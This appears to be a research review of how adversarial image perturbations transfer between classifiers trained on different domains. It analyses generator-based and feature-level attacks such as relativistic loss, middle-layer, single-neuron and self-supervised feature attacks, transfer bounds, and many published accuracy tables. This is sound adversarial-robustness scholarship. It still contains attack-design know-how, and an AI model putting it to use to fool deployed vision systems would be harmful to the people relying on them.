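Two models can have the same optimal attacks even if their features point in different directions. Stevinson and colleagues prove this for their models when one model's feature directions are a rotated or mirrored copy of the other's. The best change to the input depends only on the features' lengths and the angles between them, which rotation and mirroring preserve.

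Transfer depends on how far the data and training procedure together determine the solution. Correlation does not always make transfer easier. In the example with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two pixel values were perfectly correlated, so a classifier could use either one.

The choice of training sample can matter too. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* considers retraining the source model on a new sample from the same distribution. If the loss at a given image varies widely between training samples, an attack that maximizes one model's loss may not maximize another's. The paper finds that the loss varies less for simpler models, which typically make better source models.

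The training data seem to determine much of what an image classifier learns. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, from several random starts on each of four datasets. They compared the pattern of interference between classes across networks trained on the same dataset and found correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. But these networks also shared a label set. The measure compares the same pair of classes in both networks, so it can't be applied to ImageNet's categories and a list of warblers. The source-only attacker depends on whether networks from such different domains also converge on similar features, which these comparisons don't test.

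### Recent theory of transfer under distribution shift

Newer theory addresses the model change more directly. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* considers an attacker who has models from one distribution and attacks a target model from another. In its example, the attacker uses a ResNet-50 against a vision transformer trained on the same dataset, so the difference lies in the architecture and training.

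The paper defines the adversarial risk of an altered image as its expected failure over a distribution of models, so a low risk is good for the attacker. The risk on the target models equals the risk on the source models plus a transfer gap. For a loss between 0 and 1, the simplest version of the paper's bound states that

target risk ≤ source risk + D

D is the largest difference between an altered image's average loss on the target models and its average loss on the source models, among all altered versions of the image that do well against the source models. If an altered image fails against 10% of the source models and D is 0.3, it fails against at most 40% of the target models.

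This is an upper limit on failure, so it is the kind of guarantee an attacker would want, unlike the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. In this simplest form, however, it holds almost by definition, since D is the largest gap among a set of images that includes the one in question. Other versions measure discrepancy differently but also contain the target's loss. The paper acknowledges that the terms involving the target can't be computed and uses them to guide the choice of source models. It recommends models with diverse weaknesses and altered images that keep working after small further changes. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* also uses the same image and correct label in both risks, so the theory would need a new loss to describe an attack on an unknown label set.

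*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which concerns attacks on multimodal language models (models that take images as well as text), contains a bound of a different kind. The attacker scores a perturbation under a range of conditions on their own models, which gives an average score μ and a standard deviation σ. Now suppose that the conditions occur with different weights. Let w be the new weight of a condition divided by its old weight, and let κ be an upper limit on the average of (w − 1)² under the old weights. The new average score is then at least

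μ − √κ·σ

For example, suppose a perturbation scores 1.0 under one condition and 0.6 under another, with equal weights, so μ is 0.8 and σ is 0.2. If all the weight moves to the second condition, w is 0 for the first and 2 for the second, so κ is 1. The bound is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which equals the new average. An attacker who expects such shifts should therefore accept a slightly lower average if the scores are more consistent.

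The bound covers only conditions to which the attacker gives some weight. If the victim model behaves like neither condition in the example, its score could be 0 and the bound would still hold. *One Attack to Fool Them All* states that a conclusion about transfer needs an additional assumption relating the victim's score to the attacker's conditions. For an attack from ImageNet on a bird classifier, that assumption would be that the two domains are similar, which is in doubt.

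### An attacker who chooses a similar domain

*Learn2Weight* (2022) explicitly assumes that someone attacking a text classifier chooses a domain similar to the target's, makes adversarial examples there and transfers them to the target model. Earlier black-box attacks on text classifiers instead let the attacker observe the labels that the target gives to selected inputs. Under the *Learn2Weight* assumption, an attacker targeting a classifier that sorts hotel reviews into positive and negative might train another classifier on restaurant reviews, alter restaurant reviews until that classifier errs, and submit the altered reviews to the hotel classifier.

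This attacker knows more than a source-only attacker, because picking a similar domain requires knowing roughly what the target domain is. This attacker also alters texts from its own domain, whereas the source-only attacker alters images from the target domain. In the notation of the three-part split, the relevant rate is therefore A(f_t, χ_s), not A(f_t, χ_t).

The attack's damage is harder to measure because the inputs come from another domain. In an invented example, the hotel classifier labels 90% of hotel reviews correctly, 80% of unaltered restaurant reviews and 60% of altered ones. The attack causes only 20 of the 30 points lost, and the change of subject causes the other 10. An experiment that compared only the 90% and 60% figures would overstate the attack's effect, and would tend to overstate it more for less similar domains.

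Domain adaptation theory applies well to the unaltered restaurant reviews, since they involve one classifier, two distributions and the same labels. It implies that the classifier will make fewer additional errors when the domains are close. It does not support the idea that closeness makes the altered reviews more harmful, but that idea is still plausible because classifiers trained on similar reviews probably give similar weight to the same words, which would align their gradients. *Learn2Weight* uses domain adaptation theory for a defence that adapts the target model's parameters. This is a better use of the theory, because it provides an upper limit on errors, which a defender needs.

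## Attacks that assume domains share image features

A source-only attacker has to choose a training objective without knowing how similar the target domain is to the source. Each objective is in effect a guess about what the two domains share, such as the features in a network's middle layers. Researchers test these guesses mainly by ablation, removing or replacing one part of an attack and comparing the results. An ablation can show that a part helps, but the part may help for a different reason than the researchers assumed.

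### Changes in the source model's scores

The generator in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* learns from the source model's final scores. Let a_k be the score of label k for the clean image and a′_k its score for the altered one. Earlier generators maximised the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

−log(e^(a′_y) / Σ_k e^(a′_k))

Here y is the correct label or, for unlabelled images, the source model's own prediction. The loss is high when the altered image scores low for y compared with the other labels. Naseer and colleagues replace each score with its change from the clean image and call the result relativistic cross-entropy:

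−log(e^(a′_y − a_y) / Σ_k e^(a′_k − a_k))

They claim that the comparison gives the generator a "contrastive" signal that does not depend on the underlying distribution, and they attribute the attack's success in other domains to this signal. The subtraction removes the clean image's starting scores, but the result still consists of changes in the source model's scores for its own labels. A pattern that sharply lowers an X-ray network's score for pneumonia may have no effect on a photograph classifier.

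The formula also requires at least two outputs. With a single output, as in the original CheXNet, the fraction is always 1, so the gradient is 0. The chest X-ray experiment must therefore have used a network with more outputs or an adapted loss.

Naseer and colleagues support the relativistic loss with an argument about gradients. In an invented example with three labels, an alteration lowers the score of y from 5 to 3 and leaves the others unchanged. The ordinary loss is then 0.41 and the relativistic loss is 2.76. The last two rows of the table show how fast each loss changes as each altered score rises.

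| | Label y | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Altered score | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient of the ordinary loss | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Gradient of the relativistic loss | −0.94 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The relativistic gradient for y is almost three times as large. Naseer and colleagues argue that larger gradients make training more efficient and adversarial examples stronger, and they show the difference in gradient size on 100 images with VGG-16. The difference is greatest at the start of an attack. If the network is almost certain of y and there are many labels, the ordinary gradient is close to 0, but the relativistic gradient for y is close to −1.

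This argument explains why a generator might learn to fool the source model faster, but not why the pattern would work on a network trained on other images. Even for the source model, gradient size is a weak explanation, because Naseer and colleagues train the generator with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Making all gradients three times as large would therefore change very little.

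The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction, and Adam does not cancel this difference. In the example, the ordinary loss mainly pushes the image towards label 2, which is already the source model's second most likely label. The relativistic loss pushes equally towards labels 2 and 3. A pattern that depends less on how the source model ranks the wrong labels might well transfer better, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

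The relativistic gradient isn't always larger for images that the source model already misclassifies, although Naseer and colleagues say it is. If a clean image has scores of 1, 3 and 0 and the first label is correct, the gradient for that label before any alteration is −0.89 with the ordinary loss and −0.67 with the relativistic one. The claim is safer for ImageNet, where the relativistic gradient would start at −0.999 because there are a thousand labels.

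In their main ablation, they trained generators on paintings against ResNet-152 with each loss and measured fooling rates on ImageNet photographs. The relativistic loss raised the rate from 79.21% to 86.95% on VGG-16 and from 66.45% to 75.21% on DenseNet-121, with similar gains on two other networks. But the source model and all four targets had learned from ImageNet, so only the generators' training images came from another domain. The relativistic loss also did better in the test with separate halves of ImageNet's classes, but that test changes the labels while keeping the same source of photographs.

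A comparison in *NAT* comes closer to testing the original claim. It includes the relativistic attack and Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP), a 2018 attack that trains a generator with the ordinary loss, both with VGG-16 as the source model. Against 16 convolutional ImageNet networks, the average fooling rate was 59.2% for GAP and 60.9% for the relativistic attack. Against nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, average accuracy under attack was 69.78% for GAP and 70.67% for the relativistic attack, so the relativistic loss had no advantage when the domain changed. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the researchers trained the GAP generator themselves and downloaded the relativistic one. Still, if the relativistic loss made the pattern independent of its training domain, we would expect its advantage to grow in a new domain.

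### Middle layers as the common part

Zhang and colleagues train their generator to make the altered image's features in the source model's middle layers as different as possible from those of the original. They don't use the model's output as a training signal, arguing that a loss on the last layer may fit the generator too closely to the source task, while middle layers "presumably extract general features" that other models may share.

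Write u for the list of numbers that a middle layer outputs for the clean image, and v for its output for the altered image. The generator minimises the cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the Euclidean length of u. If u is (2, 1, 0) and v is (4, 2, 0), the similarity is 1, because the same features respond in the same proportions. If v is (0, 0, 3), the similarity is 0, because the altered image activates none of the original features. Zhang and colleagues attack VGG-16's third pooling layer, where no output is negative, so 0 is the lowest possible similarity.

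The objective uses no labels, so a difference between label sets can't affect it directly. It depends on the assumption that the bird classifier will misclassify an image whose features change in VGG-16.

Zhang and colleagues cite *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) for the claim that middle layers are general. Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's classes into two halves and trained a network on each. They then copied the first few layers from one network, froze them and trained new upper layers on the other half. Reusing the earliest layers caused almost no loss of accuracy, but reusing later layers caused more. The loss was larger when one half contained natural objects and the other man-made ones.

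Yosinski and colleagues tested whether layers from one network are useful for another task. A transfer attack instead requires two networks to respond to the same disruption. Features can be reusable without every network learning them. The study supports the idea that early layers are less specialised than late ones. Its support is less clear for the middle layers, where performance had already begun to fall. Part of that drop occurred because the split separated neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other during training.

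Zhang and colleagues test the premise more directly by training generators to attack different layers. With ResNet-152 as the source model, an early layer worked best against classifiers of everyday objects and digits, a middle layer against classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, and a late layer against other ImageNet networks. They conclude that low-level features are more similar across domains.

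The result fits the premise, but shared pre-training could explain part of it. Fine-tuning may have left much of the earlier layers of the bird, car and aircraft classifiers intact. An attack on those layers could then succeed because the classifiers inherited the same features from pre-training, even if models trained separately on each domain would not learn shared features.

The gains over the relativistic attack are consistent with this explanation. With VGG-16 as the source model, switching from the relativistic loss to middle-layer features lowered average accuracy from 69.94% to 51.07% on birds, cars and aircraft, but only from 65.97% to 59.94% on everyday objects and digits. The two groups also differ in image size and in how finely they divide their classes, so these figures don't confirm the explanation. A better test would compare bird classifiers trained from random weights with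 fine-tuned ones of the same architecture.

The layer attacked seems to matter more than the exact measure of feature change. Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (LTP), an earlier attack, maximises the squared distance ‖u − v‖² instead of minimising the cosine. Doubling all the features changes the distance but not the cosine. In *NAT*'s comparison, LTP left an average accuracy of 50.06% on the nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues' basic attack left 50.93%. The two attacks on the output layer left accuracy about 20 points higher.

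Even this large gap doesn't establish that the source and target models share middle-layer features. A generator trained on middle layers might generalise better to new images than one trained on VGG-16's output, which might do worse on bird images even when attacking VGG-16 itself. Testing both generators on VGG-16 with bird photographs would separate this effect from the effect of changing the model.

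### Random normalisation

To keep the generator from depending on ImageNet's pixel statistics, Zhang and colleagues rescale each clean image and its altered version in the same random way before computing their features:

RN(x) = σ · (x − μ′) / σ′ + μ

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation normally used for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues draw μ′ from a normal distribution with mean 0.50 and σ′ from one with mean 0.75, both with a standard deviation of 0.08.

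For the red channel, μ is 0.485 and σ is 0.229. If μ′ is 0.50 and σ′ is 0.75, a red value of 0.8 becomes 0.229 × 0.3 / 0.75 + 0.485, or about 0.58. All differences between pixel values shrink to about 31% of their original size, and so does the perturbation. A change of 10 on the 0–255 scale reaches the source model as a change of about 3. The generator therefore has to disrupt the features of a low-contrast image with a much weaker perturbation.

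The published averages can be used to check whether random normalisation helps because it imitates other domains. The table shows accuracy under attack, so lower is better for the attacker. The first two columns are averages over the four source models. The ImageNet column is an average over VGG-16 and DenseNet-169, each tested on seven ImageNet networks including itself.

| Version of the attack | Everyday objects and digits | Birds, cars and aircraft | ImageNet |
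|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.8% | 46.5% | 18.5% |
| With random normalisation | 60.1% | 39.3% | 12.6% |
| With channel-averaged attention | 63.0% | 36.4% | 13.5% |

Random normalisation gains 2.7 percentage points on everyday objects and digits, whose classifiers use different normalisation constants from ImageNet's. It gains 7.2 points on birds, cars and aircraft, whose classifiers use the same constants as ImageNet, and 5.9 points on ImageNet itself, where the training and target domains are the same. These gains are not strictly comparable because the starting accuracies differ so much, but it is hard to attribute most of the benefit to differing pixel statistics. Training under harder conditions probably explains more of it. For the ImageNet results, Zhang and colleagues suggest that random normalisation keeps the generator from fitting one model too closely.

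The choice of σ′ is also hard to explain by imitation alone. The classifiers of everyday objects and digits use a standard deviation of 0.5, so a mean of 0.5 for σ′ would match them best. Zhang and colleagues tried means of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 and chose 0.75 because larger values generally made the attack transfer better. On birds, cars and aircraft, raising the mean from 0.25 to 0.75 lowered accuracy by another 3.16 points. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on the target classifiers, which an attacker who knows only the source domain couldn't do.

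Not every kind of random variation strengthens the attack, however. Zhang and colleagues also trained generators with standard data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips images and varies their colours. With VGG-19 as the source model, this weakened the attack, raising average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft from 58.71% to 62.29%. Random normalisation instead lowered it to 47.78%. They suggest this is because standard augmentation hardly changes the input distribution, but the much lower contrast under random normalisation could also explain the difference.

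### Attention averaged over channels

A middle layer outputs many feature maps, also called channels. Each is a grid of numbers showing where one kind of pattern occurs in the image. When Zhang and colleagues gave VGG-16 a photograph of a bird, one map highlighted the bird and another responded mainly to other parts of the image. They call maps like the second biased, and assume that the average of all the maps will still highlight the object, even in a domain the source model has never seen.

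At each position in the grid, the attack averages the values from all C feature maps of the clean image and takes the absolute value. It multiplies the features of the clean and altered images by this result before computing their cosine similarity. Positions where many channels respond strongly therefore have more influence on the training objective.

Suppose the average is 4 at a position on the bird and 1 at a position in the background. Both sets of features are multiplied by these weights, so a product of features on the bird counts 16 times as much in u·v as one in the background. Disrupting features on the bird therefore improves the generator's objective much more than disrupting features in the background.

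Adding domain-agnostic attention to the basic attack lowered average accuracy by 10.1 points on birds, cars and aircraft, but raised it by 0.2 points on everyday objects and digits. Across five training runs with VGG-16, accuracy on one bird classifier averaged 52.55% for the basic attack and 41.10% with attention, with standard deviations below 1 point, so the gain on birds is not due to chance. The lack of a gain on the other datasets suggests that the average used for attention depends more on the domain than the name "domain-agnostic" implies. Zhang and colleagues point to the low resolution of some of these datasets, which makes their features coarser. A shared origin in ImageNet could also explain why attention helps against the bird classifiers.

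The two refinements usually reinforced each other with VGG-16 but not with DenseNet-169, where random normalisation weakened the features' response to the object. This made an average over channels a worse guide to where the object is.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a generator against four ImageNet networks at once, so that it had to find changes that disrupt all of them. This lowered a bird classifier's accuracy to 29.15%, compared with 52.99% when the generator was trained against VGG-16 alone. They take this as evidence that using several source models improves transfer. But training against only DenseNet-169, one of the four, lowered accuracy to 29.29%, and it worked better than training against all four on the corresponding car and aircraft classifiers. On the other five datasets, training against all four was slightly better than using the best single model. Using several models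 therefore helps an attacker who doesn't know which one suits the target, because the result is close to that of the best one, but it is weak evidence that all the networks share the disrupted features.

### Single neurons

*NAT* (Neuron Attack for Transferability) narrows the assumption that domains share a whole layer. It is motivated by a weakness of attacks like LTP and Zhang and colleagues' method, which produce nearly the same pattern on every image. *NAT* reports that in VGG-16, LTP strongly affected one channel, moderately affected a few and left 424 of 512 largely unchanged. The eight most affected channels all responded to circular textures.

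An attack on a whole layer may therefore depend on a single visual concept. If the target classifier makes little use of circular textures, the attack is likely to fail, however many other features the two models share. *NAT* instead trains a separate generator for each channel, which it calls a neuron. If f_j(x) is the feature map of channel j for image x, generator j maximises

‖f_j(x) − f_j(x′)‖²

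so it doesn't matter what happens to the other 511 channels. The assumption is that some channels represent basic patterns, such as stripes, for which other networks have counterparts.

Fully training 512 generators would take a lot of compute, so the researchers first trained each for about 15 minutes on 3.12% of the ImageNet training set. They ranked the generators by their success against DenseNet-121, another ImageNet network, and trained the best 40 on the full set. A source-only attacker can do all of this. With one submission per image, the attacker uses only the top-ranked generator.

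Under attack from that generator, the nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers averaged 40.94% accuracy, about 9 points lower than under LTP and 10 lower than under Zhang and colleagues' basic attack. They averaged 44.05% under FACL, an attack that separates features by frequency (fine patterns from coarse ones). *NAT* reports a 3.5-point lead over FACL, but the difference between its own figures is 3.1 points.

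The results differ greatly between architectures, which the average does not show. On the bird classifier built on ResNet-50, LTP reduced accuracy to 23.56% and NAT only to 36.52%. On the one built on SENet154, LTP reduced it to 52.57% and NAT to 37.64%. These results suggest that different patterns suit different targets, since one would expect a more even advantage if a neuron represented a basic unit common to all networks. On ImageNet, too, the generator that did best against 23 of the 41 target networks was not the one that DenseNet-121 had ranked first.

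Part of the improvement may come from selection, because the researchers used a second ImageNet network to choose the best of 512 candidate generators. They reply that earlier attacks also needed a second model to choose the layer, but those attacks chose from far fewer options. Comparing the chosen generator with a generator for a random neuron, or with the best of 512 generators trained on the whole layer, could isolate the benefit of attacking a single neuron.

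The published ablation varies only the network used for ranking. With 40 submissions per image, average accuracy was 14.6% when VGG-16 itself ranked the neurons, 13.6% with DenseNet-121 and 9.5% with ResNet-152. The attack works without a second network, at least when the attacker can try 40 altered versions of each image. With only one submission, the result depends on the top-ranked neuron, so the effect of the ranking could be larger. The researchers note that the target classifiers all derive from ResNet designs, which may favour ResNet-152.

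*NAT* infers from its ImageNet results that different networks contain similar neurons. Success rates can't establish this, because a striped pattern may confuse a target classifier that has no neuron for stripes. To test for similar neurons, someone with access to the target could look for a channel that responds to the same images as the attacked channel and check whether disrupting it changes the prediction.

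### Features learned without the source labels

Another approach replaces the source classifier with a network that has learned less task-specific image features. CDTA, a cross-domain attack by Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), trains a feature extractor on the source domain using contrastive spectral training. Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar features to different versions of the same image. The spectral method varies the image's frequencies, so the extractor learns features that change little when the frequencies do. CDTA then disrupts the outputs of both the extractor's middle layers and its final layer.

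CDTA relies on the assumption that features which remain stable when an image's frequencies change will also be useful in other domains. This is reasonable because domains often differ in texture and sharpness. Outperforming an attack on VGG-16 would not confirm the assumption, because CDTA differs from that attack in both its training method and the layers it attacks. To test the assumption, one would train the extractor with and without the frequency changes and attack the same layers each time.

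*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and tests many of them under common conditions. The latest generator-based method it lists, DSVA, extends Zhang and colleagues' objective to two vision transformers trained without labels. DINO supplies features of the image's overall structure, and MAE supplies features of local texture. The generator reduces the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed images in both sets of features.

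However, DSVA did not outperform the older attacks on most targets in tests by Wang and colleagues. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-like images, a budget of 16, eight ordinary networks and five defences.

| Generator-based attack | What its training objective uses | Average success rate | Success against ViT, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseer and colleagues | Changes in the output scores | 69.6% | 38.3% |
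| LTP | Distance between middle-layer features | 75.1% | 53.5% |
| DSVA | Structure and texture features learned without labels | 58.5% | 56.3% |

DSVA had a small lead on ViT but was far behind LTP on Swin, another vision transformer, with 53.1% against 94.1%. The attacks use different source models as well as different objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning without labels. All the targets are ImageNet networks or defences, but features learned without labels would be most valuable when the label set changes. The review's generator comparison also leaves out Zhang and colleagues' attack, CDTA and *NAT*.

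The review's tests of attacks without generators give further evidence that the choice of features within a layer matters. All the attacks described here used ResNet-50 as the source model. MI-FGSM, a standard attack on the output layer, had a success rate of 57.9% against VGG-16 and 14.5% against ViT. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) disrupts middle-layer features in proportion to their influence on the source model's output, which it estimates from randomly masked copies of the image. Its success rate was higher against VGG-16, at 71.2%, but lower against ViT, at 12.6%. A later attack, RPA, estimates the influence by masking patches of various sizes, and it reached 85.8% against VGG-16 and 35.9% against ViT.

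Targeting middle layers therefore doesn't guarantee better transfer, even within ImageNet. Wang and colleagues recommend attacking the features that matter most and depend least on the particular model. An attacker can look for such features within one domain by comparing several source models. If the target's domain is unknown, the attacker has to assume that the features these models share also matter to the target classifier.

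## Measured effects of domain mismatch

Only results on other domains can show whether an attacker's assumptions about what two domains share are correct. These results are hard to interpret because an experiment that changes the target's domain usually also changes its image size, its number of classes and how easily any perturbation changes its predictions. Experiments that keep the target fixed and vary only the attacker's resources show the effect of mismatch more clearly, but there are few of them.

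### Seven target datasets attacked from ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues test the same attacker on different targets. The table shows accuracy before and after their basic attack, with VGG-16 as the source model and a budget of 10. The figures for birds, cars and aircraft are each averaged over three classifiers. Because the classifiers start from different accuracies, the last column gives the drop as a share of the clean accuracy.

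| Target dataset | Image width in pixels | Classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 10 | 93.78% | 57.38% | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 100 | 74.27% | 22.47% | 70% |
| STL-10 | 96 | 10 | 77.59% | 69.45% | 10% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 32 | 10 | 96.03% | 90.44% | 6% |
| Birds | 448 | 200 | 86.91% | 47.92% | 45% |
| Cars | 448 | 196 | 93.56% | 59.89% | 36% |
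| Aircraft | 448 | 100 | 92.07% | 45.38% | 51% |

Average accuracy falls from 85.42% to 59.94% on the first four datasets and from 90.85% to 51.07% on the other three. The four results behind the first average differ widely. Chance doesn't explain the differences, since the standard deviation on each of the four datasets was about 0.3 points when the researchers trained the generator five more times.

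A change of domain doesn't always weaken the attack. In the baseline, where the source model and the target share a domain, the same generator lowers the average accuracy of five ImageNet networks outside the VGG family from 75.6% to 33.8%, a relative loss of 55%. In the other domains, the aircraft classifiers lose almost as much of their accuracy, and the CIFAR-100 classifier loses more.

The effect of domain mismatch also depends on the attack. The next table compares average accuracies under the generator and three methods that compute a new perturbation for every image, again with VGG-16 as the source model. PGD and the diverse inputs method (DIM) both attack the output layer, and DIM also transforms the image at random at each step. Self-supervised perturbation (SSP) disrupts features inside the network.

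| Attack | Five ImageNet networks | Birds, cars and aircraft | Everyday objects and digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 90.9% | 85.4% |
| PGD | 53.4% | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| DIM | 24.7% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| SSP | 37.9% | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| Basic generator | 33.8% | 51.1% | 59.9% |

On ImageNet, DIM is clearly the strongest of the four attacks, but an attacker who chose it for that reason would leave classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft 20 points more accurate than the generator would. The gap is even larger with DenseNet-169 as the source model. DIM and the generator then reduce accuracy on ImageNet to about the same level, 11.43% and 12.05%, but on birds, cars and aircraft they reduce it to 68.06% and 29.23%. This is a serious problem for a source-only attacker, who can test attacks only on ImageNet networks.

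DIM may do worse in new domains because it attacks the output layer, which is tied to ImageNet's labels. That can't be the whole explanation, since SSP attacks features and still trails the generator by 15 points on birds, cars and aircraft. A generator trained on 1.2 million photographs may depend less on how VGG-16 responds to a single image.

### Why some targets resist

Similarity of content does not predict which targets are easy to attack. STL-10's photographs reportedly come from ImageNet, although Zhang and colleagues do not discuss their origin. If this is right, the target dataset with the most similar content is one of the two hardest to attack, with its classifier losing only 10% of its accuracy.

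Image size may also affect transfer, since Zhang and colleagues point to coarser features in small images such as CIFAR's. It does not appear to be the main obstacle, because the CIFAR classifiers resist much less than the STL-10 classifier, whose images have nine times as many pixels, while SVHN has the same image size as CIFAR and resists best of all. Size may still matter in combination with other properties, since a blob eight pixels wide spans a quarter of the width of a CIFAR image but less than a fiftieth of the width of a bird photograph. Separating these effects would require training classifiers on the same photographs at several sizes.

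The pixel statistics used for normalisation can't explain the order either. All four classifiers of everyday objects and digits use the same mean and standard deviation, yet the loss is 70% on one dataset and 6% on another.

The number of classes probably affects how much accuracy a classifier loses. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both consist of tiny photographs of everyday things, but the classifier with 100 labels loses a much larger share of its accuracy. With more labels, an image is likely to be closer to a decision boundary. But the car classifiers have 196 labels and lose less than the CIFAR-10 classifier, so the number of classes can't determine the loss on its own.

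Some targets may also be fragile whatever the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested nine attacks, including variants of their own, with VGG-16 as the source model. Under all nine, the CIFAR-100 classifier lost the largest share of its accuracy, followed by those for CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN. The attacks rest on different assumptions about what domains share, so the constant order suggests that the ranking depends largely on the targets. Random noise with the same budget on each target would be a useful control. If noise alone considerably reduced the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy, less of its loss under attack would be due to anything it shares with VGG-16.

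### Birds as the source domain

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues reverse the running example. The attacker has a ResNet-50 bird classifier and trains the generator on the 5,794 photographs in a bird test set. The table compares this attacker with one who has ResNet-152 and the ImageNet training set, the closest match in architecture among the main experiments. For birds, cars and aircraft, the table averages results over the SENet154 and SE-ResNet101 classifiers.

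| Target | Clean accuracy | Attack from birds | Attack from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 86.7% | 40.4% | 52.5% |
| Cars | 93.2% | 68.3% | 60.7% |
| Aircraft | 92.0% | 57.9% | 41.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 82.6% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 71.4% | 69.9% |
| SVHN | 96.0% | 91.7% | 89.5% |

The attack from ImageNet is stronger on every dataset except birds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs a large dataset such as ImageNet. This is plausible, but the comparison changes the number of images, their variety and the source model all at once. Training a generator on 5,794 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs would show how much of the difference is due to the number of images alone.

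In this experiment, choosing a good source model helps the attacker more than knowing the target domain. In the first row, an attacker with a bird classifier and bird photographs leaves the two target bird classifiers with an accuracy about 12 points lower than an attacker with ImageNet and ResNet-152 does. An attacker with ImageNet and DenseNet-169 does better than the bird attacker, leaving an average accuracy of 34.2% on the same classifiers, even though the bird attacker trains on test photographs from the target dataset.

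The bird attack also lowers the average accuracy of seven networks on ImageNet from 74.17% to 44.15%. But the bird classifier almost certainly started from ImageNet weights, so this result doesn't measure how well knowledge of birds alone transfers to ImageNet.

### Source and target models with different training data

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, kept the target model fixed and changed the source model's training data. They built two datasets, A and B, from different parts of ImageNet. Each has 15 broad classes, and the two share ten class labels but no images. For example, the "bird" class includes jays and magpies in A, and robins and chickadees in B.

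The source models are ResNet-50 networks, the target is a DenseNet-121, and the budget is 16. The researchers compare a standard attack on the output layer with a feature attack that makes an image resemble the goal class in five layers of the source model. The feature attack can also include the output layer. Because the attacks are targeted, the table gives two rates for the target trained on dataset B. The share of images the target gets wrong is before the slash, and the share it assigns to the goal class is after it.

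| Source model's data | Output layer only | Five inner layers | Inner layers and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset B, as for the target | 33.5% / 21.4% | 79.7% / 75.4% | 81.8% / 78.5% |
| Dataset A, no shared images | 37.8% / 11.7% | 76.5% / 61.9% | 77.0% / 63.1% |
| All of ImageNet | 16.4% / 3.3% | 59.2% / 45.5% | 48.8% / 36.3% |

Without shared training images, the full feature attack causes errors only 4.8 points less often, but it reaches the goal class 15.4 points less often. The attack on the output layer causes errors slightly more often. A targeted attack that misses its goal class may still cause an error, so different training data seem to reduce the attacker's ability to choose the predicted class more than the ability to cause mistakes.

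More surprisingly, the last row shows that a source model trained on all of ImageNet, which includes every image in the target's training set, is a much worse basis for the attack than a model trained on dataset A, which includes none of them. Labels of similar breadth are therefore more useful here than shared images. Turning a robin into a chickadee crosses a class boundary in a network with 1,000 labels, but the target classifies both as birds. An attacker with ImageNet and an unknown target has the same difficulty if the target uses broad categories.

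Including the output layer also weakens the attack in this case. It raises the error rate by 2.1 points when both models learned from dataset B, but lowers it by 10.4 points when the source model learned from all of ImageNet. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the two models' decision boundaries are too different for the output layer to help. The target and the inner-layer part of the attack stay the same, so this is more direct evidence against relying on source labels than a comparison of two unrelated attacks would be.

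The researchers also tried the opposite case, in which the target was trained to recognize all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the source model only a few broad ones. With 15 classes in the source model's dataset, the full feature attack caused errors on about 60% of images. A third dataset, with 20 classes, raised this to 81.1%. When both models were ordinary ImageNet networks, the figure was 90.9%. More variety in the source domain therefore seems to make the attack considerably more effective, although the larger dataset may also have contained more images.

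These attackers had advantages that a source-only attacker lacks. All the data came from ImageNet, and even datasets A and B shared two thirds of their labels. The researchers also chose the best layers of ResNet-50 by testing attacks on an ImageNet-trained DenseNet-121, and the targets in the later tests had that same architecture. The separation between A and B is complete only if the models trained on them started from random weights.

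### Data source, architecture and class balance

Alecci and colleagues ran 12,960 tests on 72 models they had trained with different data sources, architectures and class balances. They tested seven attacks computed on a source model and six simple transformations, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square.

The experiments set a very loose limit on visible change. Each attack used the strength that maximised its success on the source model while keeping the altered images' average structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals at 0.4 or higher (identical images score 1). For most of the computed attacks, the search allowed changes of up to 0.3 of the pixel range, or about 77 on the 0–255 scale. Success under these conditions is little evidence of how well an attacker would do if limited to changing each value by at most 10.

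Architecture had the clearest effect. The computed attacks did better in all four cases where the source model and target had the same architecture, including the two in which their images came from different search engines. They almost failed when the architectures differed, and the simple transformations were most competitive in those cases. Comparing each of the six transformations with each of the seven computed attacks in all eight cases gives 336 comparisons per task. The transformations did better in 79 for bikes and motorbikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women. A transformation needs no source model, so an attacker who expects a large mismatch might lose little by using one.

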